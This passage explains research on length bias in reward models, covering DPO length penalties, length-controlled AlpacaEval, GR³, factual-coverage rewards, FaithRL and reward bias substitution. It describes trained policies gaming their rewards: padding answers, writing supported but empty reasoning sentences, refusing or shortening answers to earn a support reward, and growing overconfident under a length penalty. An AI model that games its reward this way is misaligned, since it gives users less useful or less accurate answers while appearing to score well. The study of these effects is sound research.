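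ODIN assumes that any part of the score that rises with length isn't quality. But thorough answers are often longer because they cover more, so a quality score uncorrelated with length can't fully reward thoroughness.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues put the penalty into the derivation. They replace the reward with $r(x,y)-\alpha n(y)$ and solve for the ideal policy as before, which adds one term to the DPO loss:

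$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha(n_w-n_l)\right)$$

Here $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. The length term penalises length despite its plus sign. Training increases the expression in brackets, and a longer preferred answer already makes that expression larger, so the policy learns less from that pair. At the start of training, standard DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha=0.01$, the weight falls to 0.38 if the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and rises to 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

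In the dialogue data that Park and colleagues used, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Standard DPO amplified this small difference, producing answers about twice as long as either. Adding a length penalty to DPO kept answers much closer to their length before training.

Among policies whose answers were equally long, those trained with the length term had win rates close to 20 per cent higher on dialogues and 15 per cent higher on summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. The policies without the term had reached that length through a larger $\beta$, which strengthens the KL constraint, so the length term restrains length with a smaller loss in win rate. At the same $\beta$, adding the term shortened answers without a statistically significant change in win rate. This is encouraging because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, but the experiments used one model size and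 two datasets.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* changes how DPO calculates an answer's likelihood so that length counts for less. It reports outputs 10 to 40 per cent shorter, with better performance.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

If a judge prefers long answers, a policy that writes less may look worse than it is. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences on AlpacaEval. In simplified notation, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

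$$\sigma\!\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{n_m-n_b}{s}+\psi\gamma_x\right)$$

The term $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The lengths of the two answers are $n_m$ and $n_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ is the estimated effect of length. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the corrected win rate.

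Suppose $\theta$ and $\psi$ are zero and $\phi=0.5$. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's then wins 59 per cent of the time, and the length-corrected win rate is 50 per cent.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. A GPT-4 model, which was also the baseline, had these win rates:

| Prompt | Ordinary win rate | Corrected win rate |
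|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| No instruction about length | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports using it to rank models, but Arena voters may also prefer long answers, so agreement with them doesn't show that the correction removed the effect of padding.

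The regression uses only the length of each answer. If a detailed answer wins because it includes a useful warning, the regression can attribute the win to length and remove the credit for the warning. It can't be used to tell whether the 14-point advantage of the detailed answers came from information or padding. The correction also extrapolates when a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, because there are few examples of equal length to fit.

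The correction can also reward missing content. The researchers cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent, but the corrected rate was 25.9 per cent because the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

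### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtraction itself causes much of the damage. They propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which works with GRPO. If an answer has reward $R$ and length $n$, and the average length in its group is $\bar n$, the new reward is

$$\hat R=R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,n/\bar n}$$

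With $\alpha=0.33$, the value used for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75 per cent of its reward. An answer half that length keeps 86 per cent, and one twice that length keeps 60 per cent.

The benefit of multiplying is clearest when every answer fails. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, two of 100 tokens and two of 300, all with a reward of zero. Subtracting 0.001 per token gives rewards of −0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.3. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. GR³ multiplies each reward by a length factor, so length generally matters more for answers with higher rewards and has no effect on these four, whose rewards remain zero.

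Other methods get a similar result by penalising length only in correct answers, though *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that mixing length into the reward this way often lowers performance. These methods also require separating right answers from wrong ones, which a reward model's continuous score doesn't do. When Li and colleagues tried several cut-off scores for chat, every cut-off performed worse than plain GRPO, and answers became shorter than before training.

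Dividing by the group's average length allows more text for questions that need it. A competing method divides by the standard deviation instead. On easy questions, where answers are all about equally long, the standard deviation is tiny, so a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, one policy trained this way wrote a single garbled line of reasoning and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

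The researchers choose the largest $\alpha$ at which an answer with its group's highest reward and the group's average length almost always has an advantage of at least zero, so that training doesn't discourage it. A longer answer with the same reward can still get a negative advantage, even if it is longer for a good reason.

For chat, this procedure gave an $\alpha$ of only 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length needs a reward 0.13 per cent higher than an average-length one to have the same score after the penalty. Such a small penalty can still matter because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which magnifies small differences when the scores are close. In chat, GR³ therefore acts almost as a tie-breaker, favouring the shorter of two answers with nearly equal rewards. This helps against padding that doesn't raise the reward, but a vague overview that the reward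 model scores highly would keep its advantage.

Li and colleagues tested chat answers on two benchmarks scored by LLM judges, Arena-Hard-Auto and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| With GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| With GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
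| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| With GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| With GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

The Arena-Hard-Auto results are especially useful because the researchers didn't correct them for length. Any bias in the judge toward longer answers would have helped plain GRPO, yet on the 8B model GR³ scored slightly higher with about half as many tokens. GRPO's extra text therefore seems to have added little that the judge rewarded.

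The method also worked for mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, a 7B model scored 57.1 per cent after training with GRPO and 60.1 after training with GR³, while average length fell from 11,079 tokens to 7,923. On one coding benchmark, the score fell slightly, from 42.4 to 41.6, with about a third fewer tokens.

### Long reasoning steps

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the final answer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning steps by duplicating them or by instructing a language model to reword them at greater length without changing the meaning. The reward model tended to score the longer versions higher, although they contained no more reasoning.

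CoLD combines a linear penalty with a second model, the bias estimator, which learns to predict how much of a score comes from length and wordy style. The researchers add random noise to the estimator's input so that it can't rely much on the meaning. With $r$ as the original score, $b$ as the estimator's output and $n$ as the length of the step, the corrected score is

$$r^*=(r-c)\,\sigma(b)-\alpha n$$

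where $c$ sets the strength of the correction. After training, steps and their lengthened versions got much more similar scores.

Zheng and colleagues then used the scorer to choose the best of 16 solutions that Llama 3 70B had written to each of a set of mathematics problems. CoLD chose correct solutions 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 44.8 for the original scorer, and its choices were 44 per cent shorter on average. A linear penalty alone shortened the choices by 11 per cent and left accuracy at 44.8. (Another table in the paper puts this last figure at 43.2, and the researchers conclude that a penalty alone can remove useful steps. But only 44.8 fits the average they report, so this particular evidence is weak.)

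These results come from choosing among finished solutions without shortening any of them. In a smaller experiment, the researchers also trained a policy with the corrected scores, and it became more accurate and more concise.

### Concise training data

A model can also learn to be brief from its training data, without a length penalty. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, tested this with models that answer questions about images. It trained otherwise identical models on a public dataset and on a curated version of it.

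The curated models averaged about 30 tokens per answer, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length. The 4B curated model was right 69.1 per cent of the time and Qwen 70.4 per cent, but each correct answer from Qwen took about 35 times as much computation.

At equal length, the curated models were also 17.55 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the original dataset. Curation therefore improved the answers as well as shortening them, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the training examples being shorter.

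Long reasoning still helped with some kinds of question. DatologyAI grouped the benchmarks by the ability they tested, and the reasoning models did better than the curated ones in four of the eight groups at 2B parameters and in one at 4B. The two kinds of model also got different questions right, so the short answers weren't just the long ones with the padding removed. The benchmarks measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a reader would have wanted the explanation.

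### Did the answers lose padding or content?

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, came closest to measuring this for mathematical reasoning. They sampled several answers to each problem during training and calculated the correlation between length and correctness. A negative correlation means shorter answers are more often right, so the model can probably write less without losing accuracy, while a positive one suggests that it needs the longer reasoning.

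The correlation was negative at first. As a length penalty shortened the answers, the correlation moved towards zero and accuracy fell, and accuracy fell faster with a larger penalty. This fits a policy that first drops redundant reasoning and then drops reasoning it needs.

Wang and colleagues propose a method called ICR, which gives extra weight to the shortest correct answer in each group instead of charging for tokens. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, with averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

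| Training | Mean tokens | Mean accuracy | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5,998 | 70.6% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| Penalty based on a fixed length | 4,311 | 67.6% | 60.7% | 95.5% |
| Penalty relative to the group | 3,967 | 64.4% | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ICR | 5,133 | 71.7% | 67.5% | 96.1% |

The group-relative penalty lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points on AIME's competition problems but by only about one point on GSM8K's school problems. So the penalties did remove content, mostly on hard problems. ICR shortened answers by 14 per cent compared with GRPO and slightly improved accuracy, so most of what it removed was probably redundant.

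The evidence is less direct for chat answers. The GR³ results suggest that much of the text GRPO added was padding, because a judge didn't score answers lower without it, but judges can overlook useful content and reward vague text. Only CoLD's test compared steps with the same meaning at different lengths, and it tested the scorer rather than the policy's own answers. None of these studies broke chat answers into subclaims and checked which ones a shorter answer had lost, so they don't show whether GRPO's 1,165 extra tokens were mostly summaries and stock phrases or included useful details, such as the warning that the museum is also closed on Tuesday.

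## Rewarding information and penalising empty claims

A length penalty charges the same for every token, whether it belongs to a compliment or a warning. A developer could also give credit for what an answer tells the reader. This formula illustrates the idea and is not a published method:

$$R(y)=\sum_{c\in S(y)}w(c)-\alpha\,n(y)$$

$S(y)$ is the set of subclaims in the answer that a source supports, leaving out any that follow from others in the set. The weight $w(c)$ is the surprisal of subclaim $c$, as in CORE. $n(y)$ is the number of tokens, and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token.

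### Scoring four replies

Suppose a user asks, "Can I visit the museum on Monday or Tuesday?" and this time doesn't mention the opening days. Here are three possible replies:

- Dense: "No, it is closed on Mondays. It is also closed this Tuesday, for a public holiday. On Wednesday it opens at ten."
- Padded: "Great question! No, it is closed on Mondays. This means that you cannot visit that day. Opening hours can depend on many factors. Planning ahead is always a good idea."
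- Evasive: "It depends."

Suppose the probability is 0.4 that a museum closes on Mondays, 0.02 that it closes this Tuesday, and 0.3 that it opens at ten on Wednesday. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.92, 3.91 and 1.20. Each word and punctuation mark counts as one token and carries a penalty of 0.02.

| Reply | Tokens | Total weight | Token cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 27 | 6.03 | 0.54 | 5.49 |
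| Padded | 36 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Evasive | 3 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

This is the right order. The padded reply would score 0.70 if it stopped after "No, it is closed on Mondays." The next claim adds no weight because the answer entails it, and the two general remarks add almost none because their probability is close to one.

The formula fails on a fourth reply: "The building dates from 1911. Its architect was born in Turku. The roof has 14,000 slates." If all three facts are true, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0005, their total weight is 19.11. Subtracting a penalty of 0.38 for the 19 tokens leaves a score of 18.73, more than three times that of the dense reply, even though this reply doesn't answer the question. A higher penalty per token makes the problem worse, because the trivia has about 1.0 of weight per token and the dense reply only 0.22. At a penalty of 0.25 per token,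 the dense reply scores −0.72 and the trivia still scores 14.36.

This formula also rewards guessing, because a false claim is penalised only for its length. An eight-token guess with a 10 per cent chance of being true has a weight of 2.30, so it adds 0.23 to the reward on average, while its length subtracts 0.16. A policy could therefore increase its reward by writing dozens of such guesses, although nine in ten would be false. The reward needs a deduction for unsupported claims and some way to recognise relevance, and experiments with real models show that results depend heavily on the details of both.

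### Credit only for supported answers

The strictest penalty for unsupported claims gives an answer no credit if it contains even one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* to train two open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a variant of GRPO. A long answer received a reward of 1 if an LLM judge found support for every claim, and 0 otherwise.

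The judge could also deduct up to 0.2 for formatting faults such as meaningless repetition, and up to 0.2 for low "information density". Despite its name, the second deduction worked against concise answers. A sufficient answer with no extra details lost the full 0.2, one with some relevant additions lost 0.1, and a rich, comprehensive one lost nothing.

Even so, the models made fewer claims after training. On FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of questions about a supplied document, the average number of claims in Qwen's answers fell from 8.5 to 4.2, while the share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from 47.1 to 79.4 per cent. MiMo's average fell from 14.2 to 5.4 claims, and its share rose from 35.0 to 79.4 per cent.

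An all-or-nothing rule makes this likely even if the model learns no new facts. If each factual sentence has an independent 95 per cent chance of being supported, an answer with 16 of them earns the reward 44 per cent of the time, and one with five earns it 77 per cent. The evaluation also counted an answer with no claims as correct. On biographical questions from FActScore, human evaluators found that the trained Qwen model refused about 30 per cent of the time. Refusing is better than inventing a biography, but it means part of the gain in accuracy came from answers with no information about the person.

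### Credit for more claims

Wang and colleagues regarded overly brief answers as reward hacking and tried two other rewards to prevent them. For the first, a judge compared each answer with one from the model before training, and the new answer earned a point if the judge found it more informative. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy. This reward did not meaningfully raise the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many false statements that the judge still preferred the shorter, more accurate ones.

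The second reward was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. It made answers longer late in training, but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared on all three long-form benchmarks. As described, the ratio counts claims even if they are false, repeated or irrelevant. The study's main accuracy measure may overstate the loss, though, because it counts an answer as correct only if every claim in it is, so longer answers fail more often even when each claim is as reliable as before.

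Counting claims worked better in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model and compared a reward for factual precision alone with one that also counted claims. They also tested their own method, KLCF, which uses a checklist of facts. They made the checklist by sampling eight answers to each question from a base model and keeping the important claims that Wikipedia supported. KLCF rewards covering these facts correctly and making claims that a separate model rates as truthful, and it penalises excessive length.

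| Reward | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3% | 76.0% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| Factual precision | 40.6% | 78.0% | 47.2% | 64.7% |
| Precision and number of claims | 65.2% | 75.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% |
| KLCF | 66.8% | 78.3% | 66.3% | 59.7% |

Adding the claim count to the reward raised recall substantially but lowered precision somewhat. But such benchmarks usually measure recall much as VeriScore does, by counting supported claims towards a fixed target, so rewarding the number of claims is close to rewarding the test score itself. KLCF had better recall and precision than the claim count on both benchmarks, which suggests that specifying which facts deserve credit helps.

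### A list of points for each question

In a later study, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote such a specification for every question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a good answer should cover, marking them as required or optional, and a third model merged the two lists. If an answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage score is

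$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\[8pt] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

An answer gets credit for optional points only after it has covered all the required ones. If the list has no optional points, full coverage scores 0.8. The support score, $G$, is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence and 0 otherwise.

For the museum question, suppose that the list requires the closures on Monday and Tuesday and that Wednesday's opening time is optional. If the judge accepts every sentence as true or as not needing support, the replies score as follows:

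| Reply | Support only | Coverage only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense, with all the padding added | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Evasive | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trivia about the building | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The list removes the advantage that the surprisal weights gave to obscure facts. It does nothing to discourage padding once an answer is complete, as the second row shows. The combined reward also gives "It depends" the same 0.5 as a complete answer with one unsupported sentence.

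Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, changing only the reward. The table gives their results on FACTS Grounding, averaged over two judges. "Support" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "claims" is the average number of factual sentences.

| Reward | Qwen: support | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek: support | Coverage | Claims |
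|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 37% | 62% | 18.4 |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 76% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Support, with small bonuses for detail and preference | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 65% | 32% | 7.5 |
| Coverage only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 29% | 86% | 32.2 |
| Half support, half coverage | 61% | 72% | 13.8 | 78% | 73% | 16.5 |
| 50% support, 40% coverage, 10% preference | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 77% | 70% | 13.7 |

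(The preference bonus went to answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. The paper's summary table swaps the DeepSeek results for the second and third rows, but coverage fell sharply in both.)

Rewarding support alone reduced coverage. Rewarding coverage alone made unsupported sentences more common, and it tripled the number of claims Qwen made while raising its coverage by 25 percentage points. The mixed rewards improved both support and coverage for both models.

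The last row for DeepSeek is the most encouraging result for reducing padding. After training, the model covered more of the listed points with about a quarter fewer factual sentences, so it probably dropped some claims that readers didn't need. With the same reward, however, Qwen wrote about 60 per cent more claims than before. The claim count also leaves out sentences that need no factual support, so a model could add greetings and offers of help without changing it. The paper doesn't report the length of the final answers in tokens.

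During early DeepSeek runs with the support reward, responses became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, which stops a model from earning the reward with a few words but doesn't prevent longer evasive answers.

The averages over the study's four benchmarks show the same trade-off but exaggerate it for Qwen. Qwen's average coverage fell from 45.9 to 33.4 per cent with the support reward. About nine of those 12.5 points came from one benchmark, where the model had to write biographies from memory. Coverage there fell from 39 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent with every reward, including the one for coverage alone, so the choice of reward can't explain that drop.

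The support reward also harmed creative writing. In one test, Qwen's win rate against a fixed baseline fell from 20.8 to 10.8 per cent with support alone and rose to 37.6 per cent with coverage alone. Part of that rise could be due to a preference for length in the judge, GPT-4.1, because the coverage reward had taught the model to write many more sentences on the other tests. DeepSeek's win rate barely changed with the coverage reward, from 4.6 to 5.6 per cent.

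### Facts found in sources

The list can also come from the documents a model has to work with. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called RioRAG. For each of 10,000 questions, the system retrieves web pages, and a language model extracts relevant facts from each page, removes duplicates and merges the rest into one checklist. An answer's score, $s$, is the share of the checklist it covers.

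RioRAG also discounts the score of any answer whose length, $n$, exceeds a limit, $n_0$:

$$r=s\,\exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{n-n_0}{\tau}\right)^m\right]$$

Here $\tau$, $k$ and $m$ control how quickly the reward falls. With $k=m=1$, an answer that exceeds the limit by $\tau$ keeps 37 per cent of its score. The discount applies only to the final answer, not to the model's reasoning. Like GR³, it multiplies the score, so shortening a useless answer does not raise its reward.

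These are the average results on LongFact. Fact recall measures how many of the facts in a reference answer also appear in the model's answer, and information density is the number of facts relative to length. The paper doesn't specify the unit of density, so density values are only meaningful when compared between rows.

| Training | Fact recall | Information density |
|---|---|---|
| None, with sources in the prompt | 49.6 | 53.5 |
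| DPO | 62.8 | 102.7 |
| GRPO with a general reward model | 54.7 | 97.2 |
| RioRAG without the length discount | 56.2 | 91.3 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 | 138.8 |

RioRAG's answers had a higher density of facts than those of the other methods and included more of the facts that readers would need. These results come closer to showing reduced padding than a lower word count would. However, a fact that isn't in the reference answer can still raise density, so the density measure doesn't exclude irrelevant detail.

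The length discount also raised recall by almost 17 points, which is surprising because a longer answer has room for more facts. Training capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off some long answers, but the paper doesn't test this. Rewarding facts was not enough by itself. Without the discount, the average answer grew during training while the reward stayed almost flat. With it, answers first grew and then became shorter, and the reward remained stable.

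Wang and colleagues observed that the score hardly rose, which doesn't fit well with their description of the growth as reward hacking, in which a model gets higher scores by writing more. The reward may simply have left the policy free to add text. RioRAG's use of GRPO could also have contributed to the growth if its implementation divides each answer's update by length.

### Penalising repeated reasoning steps

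*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of exploitation, in small reasoning models trained to answer questions about a supplied text. When the final answer was right, the paper's method, FaithRL, gave each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the text supported it and −1 if not. The models learned to write supported sentences that added nothing.

One question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam directed the first and Henri Colpi the second, often adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It concluded by naming both directors again, without comparing their birth dates. A fact-checker would accept most of this text. In a response with a correct answer, the basic reward would add a point for each supported sentence.

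Nie and colleagues therefore added a penalty for repetition. A separate model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the program compares these lists to measure similarity. A supported sentence counts as redundant if its similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.9.

The simplest penalty would be 0.2 for every earlier sentence that is this similar. But that treats long reasoning unfairly. Suppose that six sentences about a director all resemble one another, although each adds a detail. The second resembles one earlier sentence and loses 0.2, the third resembles two and loses 0.4, and the sixth loses 1.0, which is all the credit it had earned. The six sentences together lose

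$$0.2\times(1+2+3+4+5)=3.0$$

With 12 such sentences, the total is 13.2, so doubling the length more than quadruples the penalty, even if the later sentences are as useful as the earlier ones.

FaithRL instead links each sentence only to the earlier sentence it most resembles, called its anchor. The penalty is 0.2 times the number of redundant sentences so far that share that anchor. If each of the six sentences after the first most resembles the one just before it, the anchors all differ and each of the five loses 0.2, or 1.0 in total. If all five most resemble the first sentence, the penalty still rises to 1.0 for the sixth. The method therefore penalises repeating one statement more heavily than writing a chain of related steps.

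The researchers compared the two calculations on the same responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The simple count gave the higher total for 20.5 per cent of responses that triggered a penalty, and for 71.1 per cent of those with more than 500 tokens. Long responses may contain more repetition, which would justify a higher total, but the simple count also rises when the steps are merely related.

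The anchored penalty seems to help modestly. With it, the text supported an average of 79.8 per cent of the model's answers, and accuracy was 62.3. Without it, the same model's figures were 77.9 per cent and 61.1. Removing a cruder penalty, for repeated sequences of words, had a larger effect, lowering the figures to 74.1 per cent and 54.7.

FaithRL also used far fewer tokens during training than ordinary GRPO, averaging 337 per sample for this model against 1,027. Nie and colleagues attribute the saving to another part of the method, which cuts off the reasoning at the first unsupported step and restarts it from there. They don't report how much the repetition penalty shortened the text.

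### From reasoning steps to answers

None of these studies penalises entailed, repeated or vague statements in the answers users read and reports the effect on both length and reward exploitation. RioRAG comes closest on those two outcomes, but it penalises length. FaithRL penalises empty text, but only in the reasoning before the answer.

FaithRL's penalty would probably not work well on answers without changes. In the dense museum reply, "It is also closed this Tuesday" resembles the sentence about Mondays, so a similarity test might penalise it although it is the most valuable part. "Opening hours can depend on many factors" resembles nothing else in the padded reply, so it would probably not be penalised. Checking for entailment instead of similarity should avoid penalising the sentence about Tuesday, because a Monday closure doesn't imply one on Tuesday. The vague remark would still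 go unpenalised, since nothing earlier in the reply entails it.

Vagueness would need its own penalty. Counterfactual pairs have made reward models less likely to prefer vague answers, but that experiment didn't train a policy on the corrected scores. Such a policy would probably write fewer vague overviews like those in the pairs, but not necessarily fewer isolated vague sentences.

FaithRL's example also suggests that policies will learn to produce empty statements that a content reward fails to exclude. A policy that loses credit for a repeated claim might reword it until the entailment classifier counts it as new, or replace it with a different easy fact. To detect this, researchers would have to check the trained policy's answers with something other than the classifier that supplied the reward. They would also need to compare the policy with one trained under a plain length penalty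 to give equally short answers, because shorter answers alone might reduce the number of empty statements.

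## When removing one bias strengthens another

Reward models usually have several biases at once, so correcting one can change what a policy gains from the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how trying to correct one unwanted feature of the answers can move the problem to another. In its main example, a length penalty shortens a model's answers but also makes the model more confident and less accurate.

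### How a length penalty can raise confidence

Long answers often contain more expressions of doubt, partly because a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" adds tokens. Many reward models give higher scores to longer answers and lower scores to answers that express doubt. These biases partly cancel, because rewarding length also encourages the doubts that tend to come with it. If a developer removes the reward for length, nothing offsets the penalty for doubt.

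A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical model shows the effect. Suppose that the reward rises by $a$ for each standard deviation of length and by $b$ for each standard deviation of confidence, and that the two features have a correlation of $\rho$ in the reference model's answers. If both features follow a normal distribution, the ideal policy's averages differ from the reference model's by

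$$\text{length: }\frac{a+\rho b}{\beta},\qquad \text{confidence: }\frac{b+\rho a}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $b=1$, $\rho=-0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the averages change as follows, in standard deviations:

| Reward for length, $a$ | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (biased towards length) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 (bias removed) | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 (biased against length) | −1.5 | +1.5 |

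The reward for confidence is the same in all three rows, but confidence doubles when the penalty cancels the length bias and rises further when the penalty is larger than needed. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, confidence would stay at +1.0 in all three.

### The experiment with Llama

To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A Skywork reward model scored the answers, and the penalty deducted $\lambda/100$ points per token. With $\lambda=8$, a 50-token passage must add more than 4 points to the score to outweigh its penalty. They trained four times at each of three penalty strengths, changing only the random seed.

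They then tested the models on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and on trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the models answered in their own words. For each trivia answer, the model also stated the probability that it was right.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
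| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage at $\lambda=8$. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the damage.

Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by four, so most of the added overconfidence comes from the model being wrong more often. A reward for sounding sure could explain the higher confidence, but it is less clear why it would make the model worse at trivia. The researchers did not directly test whether the trained policy was earning more reward through confidence. They think refusals are unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, but they didn't count them. The size of the drop is also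 uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 29 to 52 per cent.

The harm also depends on the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda=4$, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of statistical significance. The harm was clear at $\lambda=8$, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than the untrained model's. A penalty that strong creates a preference for short answers rather than just cancelling the preference for long ones, as in the last row of the earlier table.

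Other experiments with length penalties had different side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Yuchun Miao and colleagues in which the policy became too cautious and refused too often, but that study did not compare its refusals with those of an unpenalised policy. *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports experiments that penalised the length of a model's reasoning on mathematics problems. Faithfulness rose in a test that adds hints to exam questions and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges using them. It also mentions some shortcuts and laziness, but describes none of the side effects as too concerning. The penalty applied to reasoning before the answer, so the result is only weak evidence of how a length penalty affects doubts that a user would read.

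### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by how it changes the trained policy's answers, both in true quality and in unwanted features that the correction didn't target. The examples below use a hypothetical length penalty for the museum assistant.

| Outcome | True quality | Other unwanted features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | Better | Unchanged | The assistant drops "Great question!" and keeps the rest |
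| Contaminated success | Better | Changed | It drops much of its padding and becomes slightly overconfident, but visitors are still better off |
| Bias substitution | The same or worse | Changed | It stops admitting doubt about Easter Monday and wrongly says that the museum is open |
| Overcorrection | Worse | Unchanged | It drops the warning that the museum is also closed this Tuesday |
| Silent non-op | The same | Unchanged | Its possible answers are all equally long, so the penalty lowers every score by the same amount |

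The sixth outcome, audit-distribution sensitivity, occurs when the result depends on which answers the developer used to work out the correction. For example, a correction based on human judgements might succeed where one based on an LLM judge's verdicts overcorrects. In one simulation, changing only the average of the targeted feature in the set used for the correction turned harmful substitution into contaminated success.

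The researchers classify the result at $\lambda=8$ as harmful substitution because accuracy fell and confidence rose by four points. If no other unwanted feature had changed, the same loss of accuracy would count as overcorrection. The name "substitution" can mislead because the definition counts any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease. In the simulated example of harmful substitution, the second feature became less common.

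### Why a fixed set of answers isn't enough

Developers often test a corrected reward model by checking whether it properly ranks the existing answers in a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't use such a test to distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the benchmark.

The proof uses four language models with different habits. Suppose that four developers each train one of them with the same corrected reward model. The benchmark gives all four developers identical results, because its answers and scores are the same. But the effect of removing the reward for length depends on what longer answers from their own model are like:

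| Longer answers tend to be | Does confidence vary with length? | Outcome of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | No | Successful mitigation |
| Worse | Yes | Contaminated success |
| Slightly better | Yes | Harmful substitution |
| Better | No | Overcorrection |

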